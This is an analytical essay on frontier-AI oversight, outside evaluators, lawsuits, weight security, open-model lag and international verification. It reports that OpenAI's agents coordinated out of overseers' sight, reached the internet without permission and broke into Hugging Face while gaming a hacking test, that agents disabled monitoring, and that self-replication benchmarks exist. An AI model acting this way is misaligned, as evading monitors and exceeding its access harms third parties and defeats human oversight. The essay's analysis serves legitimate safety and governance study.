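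Because METR kept agreeing with the overall rating, these reviews don't show what Anthropic would do if METR called a risk unacceptable. The closest case was METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. From her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat.

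So Anthropic would judge for itself whether it had crossed its own threshold. A power to block releases would have made little difference. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models that sped up the company's AI development had been built over the previous six months and not released.

Findings about safeguards have led to more direct repairs, such as the patches OpenAI says it made after the summer pilot. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also credits the British and American government institutes with "concrete improvements in our systems" after work that included safeguards against biological misuse, but it doesn't say what the improvements were. Developers have an interest in showing that outside testing works, so these claims would be more convincing if the institutes described the same faults and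 confirmed the repairs.

None of these findings delayed a release. OpenAI relied on internal tests when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the summer's pauses followed incidents rather than evaluators' reports. Anthropic also revised its own judgement. After disclosing an eleven-month gap in its biological classifiers, it raised its earlier rating of the risk from non-novel weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published three pieces of work on Anthropic during those eleven months, but all concerned sabotage or the monitoring of agents.

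### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorneys general can ask a court for orders that the AI laws don't let officials issue. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His office says the company developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He says it was one of at least 80 known incidents.

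Bonta relies on general laws that long predate frontier AI. He claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or use of property, and that it broke consumer protection law by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. He wants the court to make OpenAI test and develop models safely and give up any profits from the practices he considers unlawful.

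OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested the allegations. Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems, but that doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

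Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. The complaint says OpenAI replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If this is accurate, the state's lawyers had seen less than the three investigators OpenAI had invited in over the summer. Unlike those investigators, Bonta can now ask a judge to enforce his demands for documents.

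### What a court can order and how fast

A California judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days if the state shows that serious harm is about to happen. A preliminary injunction lasts until trial but usually takes weeks or months to get, and the judge weighs the likely harm to each side. In late November 2024, Elon Musk asked a federal judge for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's restructuring. She refused in early March 2025, and the trial came more than a year later.

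Public nuisance cases can take much longer. California cities and counties sued makers of lead paint in 2000. In 2013 a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion, and after appeals they settled for $305 million in 2019. At that speed, a court would rule on today's models long after their developers had replaced them. A settlement could come much sooner, and OpenAI might accept outside monitoring as part of one.

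The judge would also have to write an order that OpenAI could follow. An order to "develop models safely" would be too vague to enforce. An order not to run any agent without a working monitor would be clearer, and the judge could appoint an expert to check compliance. In the day-20 case, such an order could stop the model, but only if the attorney general had heard about the finding and could prove it.

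The Florida Attorney General's Office has asked a court for similar orders over harm from ChatGPT. It seeks to end the practices described in its complaint and to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Personal liability might worry an executive more than a fine the company could easily pay.

A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents and act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its settlements often impose outside assessors for twenty years, as its 2012 order against Facebook did. In 2017 Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls were working, although Facebook knew during the period assessed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in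 2019. The FTC could therefore force a developer to accept an evaluator, but a poor evaluator might give false reassurance.

Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September, according to Axios. A Senate committee can compel testimony and publish what it learns, but it can't order a company to switch off a model. It also gives evaluators a public audience. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the Hugging Face attack and wider patterns in agent incidents, according to METR.

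### Whether publicity can replace the power to stop

Publicity works much faster than a court, and frontier developers have a lot to lose from it because they need customers to trust their agents and researchers to want to work for them. The strongest argument for relying on publicity is that it has already changed the behavior of companies that no regulator could compel. Anthropic softened its publication terms within days of Reuters' report that it wanted strict control over evaluators. The company was already negotiating with the evaluators, so the article may not have caused the change, but Anthropic would have found worse terms hard to defend that week.

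OpenAI also published a new framework for disclosing incidents in September, after the summer's attacks became public. The company promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Individual employees can also have a large effect. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi credits the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, with tipping opinion towards slowing AI development. This is one commentator's reading, and several alarming incidents around the same time may also have shifted opinion.

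Publicity can also lead people who do have legal powers to act. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled monitoring and about the growing difficulty of supervising capable models. His case would have been weaker without those reports. Other developers may therefore decide to publish less.

Publicity is a weaker check when the danger is inside the company, because outsiders can't protest about a fault they haven't heard of. Transluce's terms would keep this one from the public. Reuters reports that developers often disclosed break-ins by their agents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. The researchers could find those break-ins because the agents had left the developers' systems, but a disabled monitor might leave no trace outside.

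Publicity also works as a check only if the audience dislikes the finding. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before alarmed many people who worry about losing control of AI. Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks later, and an investor could read the same finding as evidence that the company was pulling ahead of its competitors.

Evaluators could make publicity more useful by setting a deadline for it, as security researchers do. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not the maker has finished. The maker keeps control of the repair but can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely. METR has a right to publish at Anthropic, so it could do something similar there, with a much shorter deadline for a monitor that agents can switch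 off. Transluce would need OpenAI to change its terms, which currently don't allow it to publish a finding about an internal-only model, however long it waits.

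## Whether a dangerous model can still be contained

Project Zero's 90-day deadline works because a software maker can usually still fix a flaw after the deadline passes. An AI developer may be unable to fix a fault in a model by then if other people have copies of the model, or if agents running on it have already acted on computers outside the company.

Some people argue that outsiders should start checking a model during training, before it acquires the abilities that worry them. A check is useful only while somebody can act on the result. That chance could be lost if thieves copy the model's weights, the developer publishes them, or a rival builds a model that does the same things. The model's agents could also act outside their limits while the developer is still testing it or using it internally. Some of these losses are irreversible, and some can happen before the public has heard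 of the model. Evaluators who wait for the release may therefore confirm that a model is dangerous only when it is too late to contain it, that is, to keep the model, its copies and its actions within enforceable limits.

Much of this depends on how long developers keep control of a model after release. If they nearly always kept it for a year or two, evaluators could take their time with the finished model, which is easier to assess than one that changes every week.

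### Collingridge and Suleyman

David Collingridge described this worry, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could easily change it but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge thought people were bad at predicting harm, so he advised them to choose technologies they could easily correct after discovering a mistake, rather than try harder to predict. For AI, his advice would favour keeping a model on the developer's servers over publishing its weights, even if the model had passed every safety test.

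Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, made containment the central problem of *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. He observes that useful technologies have nearly always spread as they became cheaper, with nuclear weapons as a partial exception. He thinks containing AI is necessary but, judging by history, unlikely. His proposals include audits and the use of choke points, such as the small number of advanced chip makers, to gain time.

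AI makes Collingridge's dilemma worse in one respect. Governments took decades to phase out leaded petrol, but they could do it, because people had to keep buying more. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights never needs to go back to the developer.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights are computer files. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters or monitors, and the developer can't delete the copy. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of an early model, LLaMA, with approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

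*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, grades a developer's security by the attackers it could probably keep out. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professional hackers who don't put much effort into a single target. Level 3 covers criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. Level 4 covers ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 covers their top-priority operations, which might involve a thousand specialists and a budget of up to $1 billion. Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was out of reach at the time and that a developer would need help from national security agencies to reach it. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it didn't claim to be safe from sophisticated insiders or from state programmes aimed specifically at the company.

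Weight theft is one of the best reasons to start a check early. A developer that learns on release day that its model needs level 4 protection can't build that protection in a week, and by then the weights may have been on its servers for months. It has to choose its security during training, based on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

Outsiders know little about how well developers could protect their model weights from theft today, since a frank account of the weaknesses would help thieves. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could eventually examine this as well. These evaluators would have to consider the developer's own AI agents, which can combine an insider's access with an expert's skill at hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI tightened its control over access to weights afterwards, although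 gaining administrator access isn't the same as stealing them.

### Open weights and the rivals' delay

A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up most of its control over the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban those who misuse it, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. Users can often remove a model's trained refusal of harmful requests. AISI also describes benefits of open models. Organisations can run them without sending their data to anyone, and researchers can do safety work that requires the weights.

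Outsiders who want to influence the release of an open model have to finish their assessment before the weights are published. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI put its model Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave the British and American government institutes less than two weeks. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a small company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts.

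The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result suggests only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended organisations. If the institutes had found something much worse, they would have had four days to persuade Moonshot to wait. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this exercise, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had reported that success in April, about three months before an open model completed the exercise even once.

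Even a closed model's dangerous abilities can stay behind the company's safeguards only until open models catch up. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured this delay for the research organisation Epoch AI with an index that combines many tests. They found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a difference in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

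Open models seem to lag a little further behind closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from tasks that each test one skill, and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks, of which AISI had fewer. A separate study of 291 tasks estimated the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put it at the upper end of AISI's summer range, so it isn't clear that open models are still gaining.

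All these figures are uncertain. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If this applied to Epoch's index, the general lag would be closer to eight months. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to bring out their abilities. It also warns that the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April.

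An open model that catches up may also be cheaper to misuse. AISI calculated that a long run on one of its simulated networks would cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but at that price an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

### The break-ins of 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had been outside their limits since May. OpenAI had meant to keep many of them offline and apart from each other during training, but that month they began leaving each other messages on an internal system and found a way onto the internet. The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the 27 June entry, which comes from Not For Private Gain.

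| Date in 2026 | Days since the first message | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 0 | An agent leaves a message for others |
| 26 May | 14 | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | About 14–19 | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | 46 | Staff link suspicious activity to a test but see no need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | 53–54 | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
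| 8 July | 57 | After OpenAI's repairs, agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | 60–62 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | 65 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | 68–69 | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | 70 | OpenAI discloses its role |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They carried out over 17,000 actions in a weekend, ran programs on Hugging Face's servers and copied several private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability, and that the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

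Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role, it acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team had already detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's alert came six days after the main attack and concerned activity in OpenAI's own network. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

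Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several early warning signs or failed to act on them. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage didn't understand the significance of what another team had seen in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their later investigation didn't examine the two months before those events in the same way.

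Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July, the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure, and that malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September, which partly answers the question from Representative Casar's office about whether the first three were the only ones.

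Models from Meta and Google also broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. ITPro traces the faulty configurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to Irregular, an outside firm that tests models' hacking abilities. This complicates the case for more outside testing, because evaluators may need containment as strong as the developer's. ITPro also lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents companies admitted after the Hugging Face attack.

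The admissions came from companies that had reviewed their records, often prompted by an incident elsewhere. These admissions can't show how often models exceed their limits at developers that haven't looked as carefully.

### How many days are left to act

The outside assessments at OpenAI take from six weeks, in Transluce's case, to four months, in Apollo's. The time left to act on one is roughly the open models' lag minus the length of the assessment, plus any head start before release:

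*days left = lag + head start − length of assessment*

The table uses 30-day months and a head start of zero or 90 days. It assumes that an open model matches the closed one exactly when the lag ends, that evaluators can learn as much from a model in training as from a finished one, and that they report on the last day of their assessment.

| Open models' lag | Length of assessment | Days left if the check starts at release | Days left if it starts 90 days earlier |
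|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 weeks | 78 | 168 |
| 4 months | 4 months | 0 | 90 |
| 7 months (cyber only) | 6 weeks | 168 | 258 |
| 7 months (cyber only) | 4 months | 90 | 180 |

It is optimistic to assume that results would be published the day an assessment ends. METR and Redwood finished their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which was separate from the Hugging Face investigation, on 11 August and published the results on 22 October, about ten weeks later. With the same delay and a four-month lag, a six-week assessment that started at release would leave 8 days, and a four-month assessment would come out 70 days too late. With the 90-day head start, the four-month assessment would leave 20 days. The developer might hear of a problem much sooner than the public and so have more time, but governments and other companies would rely on the published report.

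The weakest assumption is that evaluators can get a head start, because a model may acquire an important ability only at the end of training. Its score can also rise after release. The Decoder reports that a budget five times as large raised GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon on hacking tasks from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Evaluators who started early would have to repeat some of their work once the model was finished, and again when users found better ways to run it.

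The end of the lag also isn't quite the same as losing control. If the closed model's developer withdrew it on the last day, open models would still offer the same abilities. Withdrawing it earlier might slow rivals a little if they were learning from its answers, but they could still catch up through their own work. The lag mostly gives a developer or government time to warn the people who would have to defend against the ability.

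OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, for example, on 3 September 2026. On 1 December, AISI reported that Astra had broken into the institute's most secure simulated network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. If open models lag 4 to 7 months behind, one could do the same between early January and early April 2027. Organisations that first learned of this ability from AISI's report would have one to four months to prepare.

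They might have longer, because the test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one important protection was switched off for technical reasons. But a typical successful run cost only $429, and the model might have done better with a person guiding it.

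This arithmetic doesn't apply to agents that a company uses or tests internally. A check that waited for release would never have started on the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it. If evaluators had begun a six-week assessment on 12 May, they would have finished on 23 June, 18 days before the attack began. A four-month assessment would have ended on 9 September, 60 days after the attack began, though evaluators could have raised the alarm before finishing. They would also have needed to examine the right system. Even so, OpenAI's own team noticed the messages within three weeks, so an outsider with the same records would plausibly have noticed them too and been harder to ignore.

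### What developers can still stop

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off for everyone. The case for early checks can understate this control. In 2026 the suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted about 18 days. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it, and deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind the July attack. Checking such models at release, or even afterwards, can still lead to a useful decision.

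Hugging Face and OpenAI also stopped the July attack within days of noticing it. The agents were running programs on other people's servers, but their reasoning took place on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end it by stopping the test. It could not have done this to a model whose weights somebody had copied.

The attack also had fairly ordinary causes. One team didn't pass on what it had seen, and OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors of the agents' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". These failures are serious, but a company can correct them. The incident is better evidence of what happens without monitoring than of whether good monitoring would have worked.

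An agent would be much harder to stop if it could copy its own weights to computers it had obtained itself and keep running there. In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills this would require. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. That December, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that success rates on such tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI still judged a real attempt unlikely to succeed, because a model would have to do many of these things in a row without being noticed.

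That judgement was reasonable at the time, but it deserves less weight now. In 2026, OpenAI's agents continued unauthorised activity for two months, partly because the people who noticed it didn't stop them. The agents also reached outside servers and regained their internet access after OpenAI had repaired its systems. They were trying to cheat on a test rather than spread, so the incident doesn't show that a model could replicate itself or would try to. But it does weaken the argument that a model would be caught before it had completed enough of the steps.

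The argument that a dangerous model can still be contained is strongest when the danger comes from a closed model's customers, because the developer can monitor them and cut off their access. It is weaker for agents the developer uses internally, because containment depends on someone noticing the problem in time. It doesn't apply to stolen or published weights, so in those cases the check has to happen before the weights get out.

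### Using the delay to prepare

Other critics think the argument relies too much on containment. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so quickly that governments could stop that ability from spreading only with increasingly intrusive controls. She would rather governments and companies strengthen their defences during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its arrival in models that almost anyone can use.

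The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that governments could enforce limits on who builds advanced AI, because the knowledge needed to build it is widespread, and they think concentrating the technology in a few companies would create single points of failure. They would put many defences where attacks arrive. For example, email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI model wrote it, and updating software helps protect it from both human and AI hackers.

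Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the same kind of system could stop millions of other attacks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. After AISI's December report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but added that the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team.

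Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Defenders can also help attackers by accident, because a fix for a security flaw in the Firefox browser may be public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, another open model, turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The Firefox team could ship its updates faster, but many organisations take months to install one.

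Four months may be enough for a software company to search its own products for flaws with the best closed model, but it is far too short to replace a national health service's old computers or to develop and distribute a vaccine. AISI's lag also covers only cyber abilities, so the buffer for biological ones may be a different length. Resilience is therefore weakest against dangers where a single failure could kill the most people.

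Toner's approach also needs an early check, because an adaptation buffer helps only people who know what to prepare for. AISI published its result for GPT-6 Astra 89 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. If the buffer lasts four months, about three-quarters of it had gone by then. AISI could have given defenders most of that time by testing the model during training and warning them privately, but it would have needed OpenAI's permission to begin testing.

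## Whether the check has to be global

Britain's institute could test GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI agreed. Most governments have no such agreement, though the same models can affect them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in September that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June 2026 and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australia could investigate afterwards but had no way to inspect OpenAI's safeguards beforehand.

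Supporters of a global check also point to competition. A developer that waits for outsiders to finish their work loses time to rivals that don't wait, and if a rival then releases an equally capable model unchecked, the wait has protected people only briefly. Open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so even a country that checked its own companies perfectly would face the same abilities from elsewhere within the year.

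### Calls for an international effort

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives and wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary. Willison (2026) gives a slightly later count of 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter and calls it the most important open letter in years.

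The letter's request is modest, since it doesn't yet involve anyone slowing down. The letter also shows that people who could slow their own companies think they need a government's help to do it safely.

Amodei followed the same reasoning in his September essay. His first step was to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic could do without anyone's agreement. His second was coordination within the industry, and his third was global cooperation, which no company can arrange. In a June essay, he had already worried that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

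He took the argument to the UN Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting that France convened. He said Anthropic would slow down as much as it needed to make each release safe, but that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company" (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). The promise to slow down is in tension with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause alone.

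Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models, and systems that would let states assess frontier models for themselves. Sam Altman asked for shared ways to measure capabilities and report incidents quickly. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted countries to agree first on what counts as an incident, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

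The ban would be the easiest of these to sign and probably the least useful alone. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme anyway. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

### What each side gains by skipping the check

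Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to accept outside checks. The illustrative numbers below show how much each rival values the result, with A's value first.

| | B accepts checks | B skips checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
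| **A skips checks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B accepts, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by accepting. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and nothing by accepting. Whatever B does, A does better by skipping, and B can reason the same way. So both skip and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both accepted.

Now suppose the two sides agree to accept checks, and each has a probability *d* of catching the other in time if it cheats. When one catches the other, it drops out of the agreement too, so both get 1. A cheat can then expect 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. This is less than 3 whenever *d* is above one-third. The honest side can expect *d*. With an even chance of detection, the table becomes:

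| | B accepts checks | B skips checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts checks** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **A skips checks** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Cheating an honest partner is no longer worthwhile. But if A expects B to cheat, A should still refuse the checks, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0.5. Verification can therefore sustain an agreement without giving either side enough reason to enter it. In this example, A should accept the checks only if it thinks the chance that B will accept them is above (1 − *d*)/2*d*. That threshold is 50% when *d* is 0.5 but only 12.5% when *d* is 0.8, so rivals with good inspectors can make a deal with very little trust in each other.

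The answer also depends on what people think the race is worth. If leading alone were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would need a 78% chance of catching a cheat. If it were still worth 4 but an unrestrained race were worth −10, because it would probably end in disaster, a 7% chance would be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, including its makers. A government that believed them would have no reason to cheat. Much of the argument over treaties is about these values, which inspections can't settle.

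### The case against waiting for the world

President Trump sees much more to lose from a global check than from the race. He told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that America was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments couldn't govern technology they didn't understand. He wanted international bodies to share good practice and help countries build their own expertise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described America's lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

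How much a check slows a country depends on the kind of check. METR's staff studied Anthropic while it was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so letting outsiders inspect a developer and report what they find needn't slow it much. A power to stop a model causes more delay, which a rival could use. The objection is therefore fairly strong against a treaty that limits training, but weak against one that only requires countries to test models and tell each other the results.

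Another objection is that a check needs only a few states and firms. Very few companies can train a frontier model. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and it depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The United States could also deal with some dangers alone. The models known to have broken into outside systems in 2026 came from American developers, so an American inspector with enough authority could have examined them all.

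That wouldn't help much against an ability that spreads through Chinese open models. The smallest group that could restrain its spread would have to include China, along with enough other countries that companies couldn't avoid the restrictions by moving. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a plan from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would combine the two approaches. According to Noahpinion's summary, which has the same title, the United States should extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power while developing verification for agreements between parties that distrust each other. The combination is sensible if China still wants a deal after years of American efforts to hold it back, which is hard to know.

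Some critics would oppose a world body even if China joined, partly because it might be slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, opened in 1957, but states didn't agree on its standard terms for full inspections until the early 1970s. A few powerful governments or companies might also capture an AI agency and use its rules to keep everyone else out. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry" of powerful AI, including between a few countries and the rest of the world, and defended open models as a remedy. An agency that restricted open models in the name of safety could make that asymmetry worse.

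States can avoid some of these problems by inspecting each other directly, without first creating a world agency. Under a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

### China's position

For several years, China has asked for a global system. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and for AI to stay under human control. It supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. It also opposes exclusive groups that hinder other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a clear reference to American controls on chips. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) again treats the UN as the main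 channel. The same month, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai.

Chinese officials have kept to this position. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that countries should give development and security equal importance. A few days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called talks with Washington an "important pathway" but repeated that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

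China therefore sounds more willing than the United States to accept global rules, but neither document offers to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. A UN system would also suit China because it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and many allies in the General Assembly, and it would gain a forum in which to oppose chip controls. Other governments therefore can't infer much from China's support for global governance about what it would let them check, though these interests don't make its concern about safety insincere.

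### How nuclear inspection works

The IAEA starts with a state's own declaration of its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors compare the state's records with their own measurements, seal containers, and leave cameras running between visits.

The agency's inspectors look above all for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a state to make one bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency also aims to detect a loss within a set time, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The target is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and a year for uranium that a state would first have to enrich.

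| Part of the system | Nuclear material | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declared material | States declare their stocks and facilities | None between states; sales and export records show where some chips went |
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Training thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in EU law and 10²⁶ in American state laws |
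| Target time for detection | One month to one year | None |

The training thresholds are a poor substitute for a significant quantity. Eight kilograms of plutonium will always be enough for a bomb, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched with 10²⁵ a little over two years later. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, which would bring more and more data centres within its scope.

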